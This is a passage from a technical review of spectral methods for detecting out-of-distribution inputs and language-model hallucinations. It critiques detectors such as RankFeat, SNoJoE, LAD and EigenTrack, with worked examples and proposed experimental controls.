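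| Method | Pretrained: AUROC | Pretrained: FPR95 | ImageNet-1K only: AUROC | ImageNet-1K only: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 67.60 | 77.80 | 83.85 | 56.64 |
| Mahalanobis | 74.72 | 61.97 | 43.59 | 81.14 |
| DICE | 70.58 | 84.38 | 91.72 | 29.36 |
| CoRP | 78.77 | 56.07 | 78.65 | 60.11 |
| GradPCA | 82.10 | 66.22 | 90.22 | 36.62 |

On the pretrained network, GradPCA had the highest AUROC of the five but only the third-lowest FPR95. It was much more consistent than Mahalanobis, which fell below chance on the other network.

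Seleznova and colleagues conclude that pretrained features help methods that test for the regular structure of ID data but hurt methods that test for abnormal behaviour, such as the energy score. RankFeat would belong to the second group.

The ViM experiments make this rule less convincing. Their BiT-S network was also trained only on ImageNet-1K, yet Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 85.70% on iNaturalist, compared with 23.30% in the GradPCA experiments. The networks differ in depth, as do the ID test images in content, but the implementation may also matter. Wang and colleagues found that including features from earlier layers reduced the average AUROC of Mahalanobis to 56%.

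GradPCA needs labelled training data, or substitute labels from clustering. It also stores up to one gradient vector per class and computes a gradient for every new input. On ImageNet, it still processed more than 100 images per second.

### SNoJoE normalises weights

SNoJoE (spectral normalised joint energy) divides the weight matrices in a network's early layers by their largest singular values during training (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy*). It doesn't examine the singular values of an input, so any later paper that describes it as detecting unusual ones is wrong.

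The division rescales a matrix without deleting any component. For example, the earlier matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2, which spectral normalisation changes to 1 and 0.5. RankWeight would instead delete the component with singular value 4 and leave the other at 2.

SNoJoE is for classifiers that can assign several labels to one image. Its score comes from JointEnergy, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don’t know?*, introduced to combine evidence from all labels:

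$$S(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{Q} \log(1 + \exp f_k(x)).$$

Three labels with logits 3, 2 and −5 give a score of 5.18. If the second logit falls to −5, the score falls to 3.06. Low scores suggest an OOD input.

Mei and colleagues argue that normalisation keeps different inputs apart in feature space. They consider layers of the form $x + g(x)$, where $g$ can stretch distances by at most a factor $\alpha$. Each layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at least $1 - \alpha$ and at most $1 + \alpha$. But dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value only guarantees $\alpha \le 1$, so the lower limit can be zero. For example, if $g$ is a single unit that multiplies $x$ by −1 and applies a ReLU, the layer maps every negative input to zero.

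In the main tests, the ID data came from PASCAL-VOC, a set of photographs with 20 possible labels. SNoJoE had an FPR95 of 5.02% on Textures, compared with 10.87% for JointEnergy, a reduction of 54%. But in the ablation, the network without any normalised layers had an FPR95 of 6.21%, so normalisation reduced FPR95 by only 19%.

The benefit also depended on how many layers Mei and colleagues normalised. On 20 OOD classes from ImageNet-22K, FPR95 was 31.37% with no normalised layers, 48.19% with seven and 28.49% with nine. AUROC rose only from 93.37% with none to 93.48% with nine. The ablation used the same OOD sets as the main tests, so the choice of nine layers may have been tuned to the test data.

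### Directions that the classifier ignores

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies SVD to the weights of the classification head and uses the result to split an image's features into two parts, one that strongly affects the logits and one that hardly affects them. The second part distinguished ID from OOD inputs better than the full activations did.

NuSA, an earlier score based on a similar idea, measures the share of a feature vector's length that lies in directions that affect the head's output. It treats a low share as a sign of an OOD input. In the ViM experiments, its AUROC on Textures was 95.50%.

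These results make it more plausible that RankFeat works because the features that remain in OOD images after its removal step point in directions that the head barely uses. The evidence is indirect because neither method first removes part of the image's own feature matrix, as RankFeat does.

### INSIDE and LapEigvals: a different target

INSIDE and LapEigvals compute spectra inside language models to detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported answers. This task differs from OOD detection because a model can answer a familiar question wrongly or an unfamiliar one correctly.

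INSIDE samples several answers to the same question, takes an internal vector for each, and sums the logarithms of the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix, with a small constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A high total means the answers differ and may be unreliable. Ignoring the constant, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give a total of 0, while 1.9 and 0.1 give −1.66. A dominant eigenvalue is therefore reassuring, because it means the answers agree.

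LapEigvals treats each attention map, which records how strongly tokens draw on one another, as a weighted graph. It computes the largest eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian and gives them to a classifier trained on answers labelled as correct or hallucinated. LapEigvals uses snapshots, whereas EigenTrack follows spectral statistics over time. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) presents EigenTrack as a detector of both hallucinations and OOD inputs.

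### Shared premise or shared algebra?

None of the other image detectors in the table below shares RankFeat's premise about the dominant component of an image's own features.

| Method | Matrix | What the largest component represents | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankFeat | One image's features | The strongest pattern in that image | A trained network |
| ViM | Features of many training images | Normal variation | Training images |
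| One line per class | Features of each class | The typical direction of that class | Retraining with labels |
| GradPCA | Average gradients of the classes | Normal differences between classes | Labelled training images and gradients |
| SNoJoE | Weights of early layers | The most a layer can stretch a vector | Training with normalised weights |

SpecGap and RankWeight borrow RankFeat's subtraction but not its premise, since neither looks at the spectrum of an input's features.

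Good results from ViM or GradPCA therefore don't support RankFeat's premise, and RankFeat's poor results on ordinary ResNets don't count against PCA residuals. On those networks, when average pooling passes on little except the dominant component, ViM tries to detect OOD inputs from the component that RankFeat deletes. ViM was the best post hoc detector on the far-OOD sets of OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, where RankFeat did worse than the plain energy score.

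## What can a single snapshot not show?

A single spectrum cannot show whether a quantity is rising or falling, or whether the current state is normal for the system that produced it. This limit matters only when an input has a history, so it isn't a weakness of RankFeat on separate photographs. Studies of changing graphs and generated text report gains from using more than one snapshot, but they rarely show that the order of the snapshots caused the gains.

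### What "static" means for each method

Ettori and colleagues criticise RankFeat, SpecGap and SNoJoE for using single snapshots and not tracking change over time. How much this matters depends on the method.

RankFeat computes the spectrum of one image's features. An isolated photograph has no earlier state, so analyzing it alone loses no information about change over time. If the image is a video frame, earlier frames could help, and one could run RankFeat on every frame and track the scores.

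SpecGap computes the spectrum of one graph. A molecule's graph normally stays the same, but a network of messages or payments changes from day to day. SNoJoE only normalises the neural network's weights, so it takes no snapshot of an input that could be extended over time.

A language model produces text one token at a time, so its output always has a history. A detector that analyses individual steps, such as LapEigvals, could keep the results from earlier steps and compare them.

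### Two sequences with the same average

Suppose a detector measures the spectral gap at five successive steps in each of two sequences. The gaps are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 in the first and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the second. Both gaps are 3 at the middle step, so a snapshot at that step cannot show that the gap is falling in the first sequence and rising in the second. The mean, maximum, minimum and variance are also the same for both, because the sequences contain the same five numbers.

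A snapshot at the last step would distinguish these two sequences, since their gaps are then 1 and 5, but it could not distinguish the falling sequence from one whose gap was always 1.

Taking more readings over time also gives the detector more evidence, which can help even if it ignores their order. Suppose the gap averages 3 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs, and each reading has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single reading then gives an AUROC of 76%, while the mean of five independent readings gives 94%. Neighbouring readings in a real stream are usually correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

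If a detector that uses 50 steps beats one that uses a single step, that doesn't show that the order of the steps matters. A better test would be to shuffle the steps, retrain the detector and see whether its performance falls.

### Why row order doesn't affect singular values

One way to include time is to stack the vectors from several steps as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values, but these values do not depend on the order of the rows.

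To see this, let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the rows of $X$, written as columns. The squared singular values of $X$ are the eigenvalues of

$$X^T X = \sum_{t=1}^{N} x_t x_t^T.$$

Changing the order of the terms doesn't change the sum, so the singular values stay the same.

For example, suppose a system has two features. Over three steps, the first feature fades and the second appears. The matrix below shows this sequence, followed by the same sequence in reverse:

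$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In both cases, $X^T X$ has 25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the singular values are 5 and 1.

Order does matter if the detector computes a series of matrices. With a window of two steps, the original sequence has singular values of 5 and 0 in the first window and 3 and 1 in the second, so the gap falls from 5 to 2, whereas it rises from 2 to 5 if the sequence is reversed. EigenTrack uses sliding windows, so token order affects its spectra only through the changes from one window to the next.

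Replacing each row with its difference from the previous row would make the singular values sensitive to most reorderings, but not to a full reversal. Reversing the sequence only reverses the order of the differences and flips their signs, and neither change affects the singular values.

This proof applies to vectors the model has already computed. A language model generally computes different vectors when it reads the same words in a different order, so the rows can still carry some information about order.

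### Comparing a graph with its own past

Huang, Hitti and colleagues (2020), in *Laplacian Change Point Detection for Dynamic Graphs*, proposed LAD, short for Laplacian Anomaly Detection. It looks for times when a changing graph departs from its own past:

1. Compute the singular values of each snapshot's Laplacian, $D - A$, and scale this list to length one.
2. Put the lists from a short window of earlier snapshots into one matrix and those from a longer window into another. The first left singular vector of each matrix serves as the typical spectrum for that window.
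3. Compute $Z = 1 - \cos\theta$ for each window, where $\theta$ is the angle between the current and typical spectra, and keep the larger value.
4. Flag the times when $Z$ rises most from the previous step.

Suppose the current snapshot is the complete graph on four nodes, whose eigenvalues are 4, 4, 4 and 0. If all the earlier snapshots were the same graph, $Z$ would be 0. If they were four-node stars, with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0, $Z$ would be 0.18. The top gap used by SpecGap would be 0 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on earlier graphs.

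LAD also ignores order within each window, because reordering a matrix's columns doesn't change its left singular vectors. It uses time only to compare the current snapshot with earlier ones.

In one synthetic test, Huang and colleagues generated 151 snapshots of a 500-node graph and changed its number of communities seven times. LAD's seven highest scores were at those seven changes. The activity vector, an older method that tracks the leading eigenvector of the adjacency matrix, detected five of them.

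This comparison doesn't show what a static detector would have missed, because the competing methods also use time. A test on US Senate graphs, which link senators who sponsored the same bill, is more informative, although it has only two labelled changes. With its usual single short window, the activity vector method detected the change at the 100th Congress but missed the one at the 104th. With LAD's two windows, it detected both. LAD detected both changes with either window alone, so the benefit of a longer history depended on how the method summarised each graph.

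A single snapshot also can't show whether an unusual event is a one-off or the start of a lasting change. For example, two political parties might cooperate once or begin a long alliance. The first unusual snapshot could look the same either way, so even a detector with a long record of earlier snapshots would need later ones to distinguish them.

### Counting nodes and edges

*A Two-Count Baseline for Change Detection on Dynamic Networks* (Ali, 2026) tests whether detectors such as LAD respond to a network's structure or only to how active it is. The baseline counts active nodes and edges, then compares their averages over the last two snapshots with their averages over the five before.

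Across ten datasets, this baseline ranked labelled events above event-free periods with an average AUROC of 75%. The best of 13 published detectors reached 66%, and LAD reached 61%. None was significantly better than the baseline. However, ten datasets are too few to detect small differences, and the baseline scored highest on only two of them.

One dataset records which students in a dormitory were near each other. Over Christmas 2008, the number of active students fell from 34–43 a day to 3–8. LAD correctly raised an alarm, but using the two counts also produced one. The alarm therefore doesn't show that LAD detected a change in the pattern of contacts.

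The same problem affects LAD's synthetic test. With the settings that Huang and colleagues used, each node has on average about 137 neighbours when there are two communities, 50 when there are four and 35 when there are ten. All seven changes alter the number of edges substantially, so counting edges should be enough to detect them.

Ali repeated this kind of test while keeping the expected number of neighbours fixed. The two counts then had an AUROC of 40%, which was not distinguishable from chance, and LAD did not differ significantly from them. Four detectors that compare the same nodes across snapshots could use information that LAD discards, and they reached 87% to 97%.

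If two students swap all their contacts, for example, their rows trade places in the Laplacian, as do their columns, but its singular values stay the same. *Laplacian Change Point Detection for Single and Multi-view Dynamic Graphs* (2023), a later paper on LAD, also points out this property. The property is useful when node labels are unreliable, but it prevents LAD from detecting such a swap.

These results support comparing a network with its past, since the two counts also make that comparison. They give much less support for using the Laplacian spectrum to make it.

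### OOD detection in dynamic graphs

Change detectors compare a graph with its own history, while OOD detectors compare it with the training distribution. *Evidential Spectrum-Aware Contrastive Learning for OOD Detection in Dynamic Graphs* introduces EviSEC, which tests whether a whole window of snapshots comes from that distribution. A recurrent unit updates the weights of EviSEC's graph network from one snapshot to the next, so the output can depend on the order of the snapshots.

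EviSEC uses the graph spectrum only during training, when it creates artificial OOD graphs by discarding some of the smoother patterns. Its detection score is an uncertainty $u$. Substituting the definitions of its terms gives

$$u = \frac{Q}{\sum_{k=1}^{Q} \exp f_k(x)}, \qquad -\log u = S(x) - \log Q,$$

where $S(x)$ is the ordinary energy score. Ranking inputs by EviSEC's uncertainty is therefore the same as ranking them by the energy score of its trained network. Any advantage must come from the network and its training.

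The table shows AUROC in percent on six dynamic graphs. The OOD graphs came from a stochastic block model, which creates random graphs with communities. GNNSAFE is an energy-based detector for static graphs, and SLADE detects anomalies in dynamic graphs.

| Dataset | Energy | GNNSAFE | SLADE | EviSEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-OTC (bitcoin trust) | 58.80 | 87.02 | 74.35 | 96.39 |
| BC-Alpha (bitcoin trust) | 50.33 | 89.66 | 66.40 | 97.14 |
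| UCI (student messages) | 50.68 | 62.41 | 59.80 | 72.09 |
| AS (internet routers) | 57.21 | 67.08 | 51.20 | 78.39 |
| Elliptic (bitcoin payments) | 50.69 | 64.58 | 48.80 | 70.61 |
| Brain (brain regions) | 34.67 | 72.12 | 51.30 | 76.73 |

EviSEC beat GNNSAFE by 5 to 11 points. But SLADE did worse than GNNSAFE on every dataset, so a method for dynamic graphs is not always better than a static one.

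The experiments also don't show how much of EviSEC's advantage comes from using information across snapshots. The ablations removed parts of the training loss but always kept the recurrent unit. Because the OOD graphs were artificial, each snapshot may have looked unusual on its own. If so, a static detector with the same training might have done just as well.

### Trajectories through a language model's layers

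Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, proposed the TV Score, short for trajectory volatility. They average a language model's output embeddings over all tokens, which gives one vector $y_l$ at each layer $l$. They then compute $f(y_l)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance between this vector and the ID vectors at the same layer. The score is the average change in distance from one layer to the next:

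$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} |f(y_l) - f(y_{l-1})|.$$

High values suggest an OOD input. The ID data were simple arithmetic problems, and the OOD data were other mathematical problems. The static baselines used the Mahalanobis distance of either the input or output embedding. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Llama2-7B, far-OOD | Llama2-7B, near-OOD | GPT2-XL, far-OOD | GPT2-XL, near-OOD |
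|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 75.89 | 60.33 | 86.26 | 83.22 |
| Output embedding | 74.86 | 44.50 | 77.95 | 79.28 |
| TV Score | 98.76 | 92.64 | 93.47 | 94.86 |

The output embedding may not reflect differences between problems, because very different problems can have similar answers. For example, 1 + 3 and the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3 both equal 4. ID and OOD problems differed more in how their embeddings changed across layers. In Llama2-7B's later layers, the embeddings of ID problems stabilized while those of OOD problems kept changing substantially.

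But the TV Score doesn't depend on the direction of change. It is 1 whether the distances at successive layers are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The main comparison also leaves out a detector that averages the distances over all layers, so part of the gain may come from using more layers. The results were sensitive to the exact formula. A variant meant to smooth the trajectory reduced the near-OOD AUROC on Llama2-7B from 92.64% to 56.99%.

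### Change over time and change across layers

The TV Score follows a path through the layers, not through time, and averaging over tokens removes their order. The word "trajectory" can refer to either path. *Hallucination Basins* (2026), for example, describes both one token's path through the layers and the final hidden state's path from token to token.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure the two separately. For the hidden state $h_t^l$ at token $t$ and layer $l$, they define

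$$\Delta_{\text{time}} = \lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l \rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}} = \lVert h_t^l - h_t^{l-1} \rVert.$$

Suppose two successive tokens both have the state (0, 0) at one layer and (3, 4) at the next. The change across layers is 5 for each token, but the change over time is 0 at both layers.

Furuya and Tanimura used these measures to predict whether answers were correct, not to detect OOD inputs. In a small reasoning model, changes over time distinguished correct from incorrect answers across many of the higher layers, while changes across layers did so at only a few depths. Their combined score predicted correctness fairly well, but counting the generated tokens was competitive. On one mathematics dataset, the score still helped when they compared answers of similar length, so it wasn't only measuring length.

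Changes across layers can be measured from a single image, because one pass through the network computes every layer. RankFeat's two-block version already uses features from two depths. Measuring changes over time requires several inputs or several generation steps, but it can also show when something starts to go wrong.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, point out that detectors that give a whole answer a single score can't locate the first error in a chain of reasoning. They score each step using changes in the hidden states. Their main method needs labels, so they trained a second detector to work without them. It beat the baselines on familiar data but collapsed when the data distribution changed.

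## Does tracking the spectrum over time detect more?

EigenTrack tracks spectral statistics as a language model generates text, and Ettori and colleagues report that it detects OOD text slightly better than simple static detectors. Their experiments don't show that tracking over time causes the improvement. EigenTrack is trained on labelled OOD examples, which the static detectors don't use, and they don't compare it with a static classifier that uses the same statistics.

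### From hidden states to a risk score

A hidden state is the vector that one layer of a language model computes for one token. In his thesis, Ettori describes six steps for each new token $t$:

1. Take the hidden states from $m$ selected layers and join them into one long vector $v_t$.
2. Stack the vectors of the last $N$ tokens into a matrix $H_t$, with one row per token.
3. Compute the singular values $\sigma_{t,i}$ of $H_t$ and convert them to eigenvalues, $\lambda_{t,i} = \sigma_{t,i}^2/N$. These are the eigenvalues of $C_t = \frac{1}{N}H_t^T H_t$.
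4. Summarise the eigenvalues in a list $F_t$ of 22 statistics.
5. Pass $F_t$ to a small recurrent network, which combines it with its own state from the previous step: $z_t = \text{RNN}(F_t, z_{t-1})$.
6. Turn $z_t$ into a probability that something is wrong, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

A high score therefore indicates an anomaly, unlike the energy score, where high means ID.

The 22 statistics include the sum of the five largest eigenvalues, the ratios $\lambda_{t,i}/\lambda_{t,i+1}$ between neighbouring ones, their skewness, and two measures of distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law for pure noise. Another is the spectral entropy, which is high when the eigenvalues are nearly equal. If $p_i$ is the share of the total that belongs to eigenvalue number $i$, the entropy is

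$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.64, while three equal eigenvalues have the maximum of 1.10.

Ettori and colleagues tried three recurrent networks: a simple RNN, an LSTM and a GRU. The LSTM and GRU have gates, which learn how much of the earlier state to keep. The network has a state of only 16 numbers and a few thousand weights. It learns from sequences labelled as normal or anomalous.

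### The cost of a spectrum at every token

The matrix $C_t$ is far too big to compute directly, but the much smaller matrix $\frac{1}{N}H_t H_t^T$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For example, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Using every fourth layer gives a vector $v_t$ of 32,768 numbers, so $C_t$ would have over a billion entries. With a window of 30 tokens, the smaller matrix is only 30 × 30.

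Each new token then requires 30 new inner products, or about a million multiplications, compared with the roughly seven billion the language model uses to produce the token. Ettori reports less than 10 ms of added computing time for windows of 25 to 50 tokens, and recommends using one layer in every three or four because neighbouring layers have similar spectra. The main practical limit is that EigenTrack needs hidden states, which commercial models usually don't expose.

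### What "close to noise" means for a short window

In the same example, the ratio $q$ in the Marchenko-Pastur law is 32,768/30, or about 1,092. For noise with unit variance, the law puts all 30 non-zero eigenvalues between 1,027 and 1,159, so the largest is at most 13% above the smallest. Neighbouring tokens in real text are related, so real spectra are much less even than this. The distance from the law therefore probably measures much the same thing as the entropy, which is how even the eigenvalues are.

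As with RankFeat's noise comparison, the KL divergence also depends on how the code treats eigenvalues outside the law's edges.

The law also assumes entries with a mean of zero, and EigenTrack's formula for $C_t$ doesn't subtract the average vector $\bar v$ of the window. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) gives the relation between the two versions. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance after subtracting the average, and dividing by $N$ in both,

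$$C_t = \Sigma + \bar v \bar v^T.$$

For example, two tokens with vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) give eigenvalues of 25 and 1. The 25 comes entirely from the average vector (5, 0), which does not reflect how the tokens differ. After subtracting the average, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average over the entries of each token's vector, not the average over tokens, so Ettori's argument that it centres the activations does not hold across a window of tokens. If every token had the vector (5, −5), the entries of each vector would average to zero, but the average vector over the window would still be (5, −5). LLaMa, Qwen and Mistral models use RMS normalisation, a variant that rescales each vector without subtracting anything.

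### The OOD test

Ettori and colleagues used WebQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, as ID data and queries from EurLex, a collection of European Union legal texts, as OOD data. Each model wrote answers of up to 128 tokens. The table gives AUROC in percent for three sizes of LLaMa. Cosine distance is a static score that uses the angle between vectors.

| Detector | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
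| Softmax | 70.1 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Energy | 83.2 | 85.2 | 89.0 |
| ODIN | 80.1 | 84.2 | 92.1 |
| Cosine distance | 81.9 | 87.7 | 92.0 |
| EigenTrack, simple RNN | 82.5 | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| EigenTrack, LSTM | 85.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |
| EigenTrack, GRU | 85.5 | 89.2 | 92.4 |

EigenTrack with a GRU beat the best static detector by 2.3 points on the smallest model, 1.5 on the middle one and 0.3 on the largest. If this trend continued, the lead would disappear on larger models.

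The results don't include error bars. With 1,000 test inputs of each kind, an AUROC of about 92% would have a standard error of roughly 0.6 points. Using the same inputs for both detectors makes the comparison more precise, but a lead of 0.3 points is still very small.

The lead also depends on the type of recurrent network. With an LSTM, EigenTrack did worse than cosine distance on both the 3B and 7B models, and worse than ODIN on the 7B model. All three networks receive the same sequence of statistics, so the sequence alone is not enough to beat a static score.

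Ettori and colleagues also tested the GRU version on four other models, where its AUROCs were between 87.2% and 95.8%. They compared their method with other OOD detectors only on LLaMa.

### Training on the anomalies

Ettori and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrack's classifier learns from labelled OOD examples, while softmax, energy, ODIN and cosine distance do not. They still call the comparison fair because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Using AUROC does remove any benefit from a well-chosen threshold, but training on labelled OOD examples gives EigenTrack a much larger advantage.

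EurLex is the only source of OOD text described in the EigenTrack paper, so the classifier seems to have been trained and tested on the same kind of OOD text. It may have learned to tell legal queries from general-knowledge questions, whereas a real OOD detector has to recognise inputs that nobody anticipated. A better test would train EigenTrack on legal text and test it on other material, such as medical records or computer code.

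The two datasets also differ greatly in subject, so a simple classifier that counts words such as "regulation" and "directive" might separate them just as well, and would make a useful baseline. LLaVa, a model that also accepts images, described photographs for the ID data and answered EurLex questions for the OOD data. Its AUROC of 95.8%, the highest in the study, may partly reflect this difference in task.

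It's also uncertain whether EurLex is OOD for these models. Ettori states that it lies outside their training distribution, but European Union law is freely available online, and such models train mostly on web text.

Ettori and colleagues criticise RankFeat, SpecGap and SNoJoE for being static, but don't compare EigenTrack with any of them. SpecGap needs an input graph and SNoJoE is for classifiers that can assign several labels to an image, so neither would be easy to include in a comparison. RankFeat would be easier, because Song and colleagues already applied it to the token matrix of a vision transformer. One could remove the dominant component from a late layer of the language model and compute the energy score from the next-token logits.

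The thesis also describes all three of these methods incorrectly. Ettori writes that RankFeat measures the effective rank of covariance matrices, that SpecGap applies a threshold to the eigenvalue gap, and that SNoJoE tracks activation norms across layers.

### Hallucination results and ablations

EigenTrack detected hallucinations somewhat better than other methods. On the three LLaMa models, its AUROC was 84.2%, 86.1% and 89.4%, between 2.2 and 3.0 points above the best alternative. LapEigvals, which analyses attention maps without tracking them over time, had 78.5%, 81.9% and 87.1%. Like EigenTrack, LapEigvals uses a trained classifier, so this comparison is fairer than the one for OOD detection. But the two methods also use different matrices and statistics, which could explain the gap instead of tracking over time.

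The data have a similar problem to the OOD test. Ettori and colleagues gave a model passages, each paired with either its own question or an unrelated one, and had a second model judge the answers. The classifier could therefore learn to recognise a question that doesn't fit its passage, whether or not the answer is false.

Two ablations are relevant to the role of time. In the first, Ettori varied how many generated tokens the detector could use. AUROC started near chance, rose most between 8 and 16 tokens, and barely improved after 32. The low start is partly due to the method itself, because a single token's spectrum has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so its entropy is always zero.

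The early plateau is harder to reconcile with Ettori's claim that failures appear as a gradual drift. With a 30-token window, the detector reaches almost its full accuracy when its first window is complete. This is consistent with a single snapshot being enough, but doesn't prove it, because the recurrent network may already have received a series of shorter windows.

These tests may contain little drift to detect, because the legal query or mismatched question makes the input unusual before the model writes its first token. Testing whether EigenTrack can detect a change would require answers that begin normally and go wrong at a known point.

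The second ablation varied the window length. Shorter windows gave a higher AUROC but took more time, and Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, considers 25 tokens the best compromise. He attributes the extra time to the larger number of windows. But if windows move forward one token at a time, the difference is small, because an answer of 128 tokens contains 119 windows of 10 tokens or 99 of 30. Windows that don't overlap would fit the explanation better, since the same answer would contain 12 windows of 10 tokens or four of 30. With only four windows, though, the recurrent network would have little to track.

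Ettori and colleagues also trained a GRU on every possible set of three statistics. On the hallucination task with the 7B LLaMa, the best sets reached about 79%, compared with 89.4% for all 22 statistics. They conclude that a small group of statistics accounts for the performance, but the drop of about ten points suggests that the others matter too.

### Three missing controls

Neither the EigenTrack paper nor the thesis reports results for a static classifier trained on the same 22 statistics and the same labels. Three controls of this kind would distinguish between the possible reasons for EigenTrack's performance.

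| Control | What the classifier receives | What the full version's lead over it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Last window only | $F_T$ from the final window | The value of all earlier windows |
| Averaged windows | The mean of each statistic over the answer | The value of anything beyond the average level |
| Shuffled windows | All windows in random order, with retraining | The value of their order |

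The first two controls should use a feed-forward network with about as many weights as the GRU, so that the comparison doesn't depend on the classifier's size. All three controls would take little compute, because the spectra are already available from the original experiment and only a network with a few thousand weights needs retraining.

The lists $F_1, \dots, F_T$ have to be shuffled after the statistics are computed, so that only the order of the snapshots changes. Shuffling the tokens first would put different tokens into each window and change the spectra. The classifier must also be sensitive to order. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which ran shuffling controls on mathematical reasoning, points out that the maximum of a sequence is the same in any order, so shuffling can't test a detector that uses only the maximum.

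*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with features that don't involve spectra. Its classifiers label each token as hallucinated or not, using 33 features per token that describe the text, its agreement with a source document and how improbable it is under another language model.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single tokens | 73.0 |
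| Feed-forward network on single tokens | 76.5 |
| Recurrent network, tokens shuffled | 79.1 |
| Recurrent network, tokens in order | 84.0 |

The recurrent network improved on logistic regression by 11 points. Of these, 4.9 came from the order of the tokens, 2.6 from combining several tokens and 3.5 from using a more flexible classifier. The shuffled version made it possible to separate the effect of order from the other two. Itkin writes in the abstract that most of the gain came from order, but order's share was 44%, the largest of the three.

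Order may matter less for EigenTrack than in Itkin's experiments. In Itkin's data, a token has a 90.2% chance of being hallucinated if the previous one was, and a 0.6% chance if it wasn't, so neighbouring tokens are very informative about each token's label. The EigenTrack experiments use one label for the whole answer. Itkin's network also reads the text in both directions, so it uses later tokens that a real-time detector wouldn't have yet.

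### Should the leading eigenvalue rise or fall?

In the RankFeat paper, Song and colleagues found that the dominant component accounts for a larger share of an OOD image's features than of an in-distribution image's. In the EigenTrack paper, Ettori and colleagues expect the opposite for OOD text, with a weaker dominant structure and a spectrum closer to noise.

The thesis contains both views. In the EigenTrack chapter, Ettori writes that representations become more random when a model hallucinates or leaves its training distribution. But in the chapter's theoretical section, he writes that OOD inputs add correlated, low-rank patterns, which would create large eigenvalues. In his survey of earlier work, he also treats noise-like spectra as normal and outlying eigenvalues as the sign of failure.

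His plots of hallucinated and factual answers are inconclusive. The hallucinated answers had higher entropy and were closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law, as he expects. But the sum of their five largest eigenvalues was also higher, and in the caption he describes their variance as both concentrated in a few directions and more dispersed.

These observations are compatible if the hidden states of hallucinated answers are larger overall. The sum of the leading eigenvalues increases with overall size, whereas the entropy depends only on each eigenvalue's share of the total. Suppose a factual answer has eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, and a hallucinated one has 12, 6 and 6. The largest eigenvalue is higher for the hallucinated answer, but its share falls from 80% to 50% and the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.04. The median eigenvalue also rises, from 1 to 6, as it does for hallucinated answers in Ettori's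 plots.

This suggests a fourth control, based on the sizes of the hidden states. The eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the vectors in the window:

$$\sum_i \lambda_{t,i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=t-N+1}^{t} \lVert v_j \rVert^2.$$

If this one number separated the two kinds of answer about as well as all 22 statistics, we wouldn't need the spectrum or its changes over time to tell them apart. Feature norm is a rival explanation for RankFeat's performance for much the same reason.

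Other static hallucination detectors also look for a more even spectrum, but use measures that don't depend on its overall size. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, and treats a high value as a sign of uncertainty. In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) stack the hidden states of all tokens in a text at one layer and count the singular values that are at least $1/\tau$ times the largest. They argue that a false statement can activate extra directions if the model has information that contradicts it.

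With $\tau = 4$, singular values of 10, 6, 3 and 1 give a D-Score of 3. If the largest rose to 20 and the others stayed the same, the D-Score would fall to 2 and the text would look more reliable. In the RankFeat paper, Song and colleagues observed a larger top singular value in OOD images. If the same pattern occurred in text, this detector would wrongly rate OOD text as more reliable.

D-Score would be a natural static baseline for EigenTrack because it uses a single spectrum for the whole text. Raimondi and colleagues report that D-Score did better than the other methods they tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a truthful but complex text can activate many directions.

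Similarity to a random matrix doesn't always indicate a failure, either. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) studied the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues of attention matrices. Neighbouring eigenvalues of large symmetric random matrices tend not to be very close together, while independent random numbers often are. The spacings followed the random-matrix pattern when Llama-3-8B answered correctly and looked more like those of independent numbers when it hallucinated. This doesn't directly contradict EigenTrack, because the matrices differ and the spacing of eigenvalues is a different property from their overall distribution.

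EigenTrack's AUROC can't show which direction is right, because a trained classifier can use a statistic whether it rises or falls. Ettori's plots don't settle this for OOD text, since they compare only factual and hallucinated answers. Settling it would require publishing the largest eigenvalue, the sum of all eigenvalues and the largest one's share of that sum for both datasets, with and without subtracting the average vector.

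### Replications and larger models

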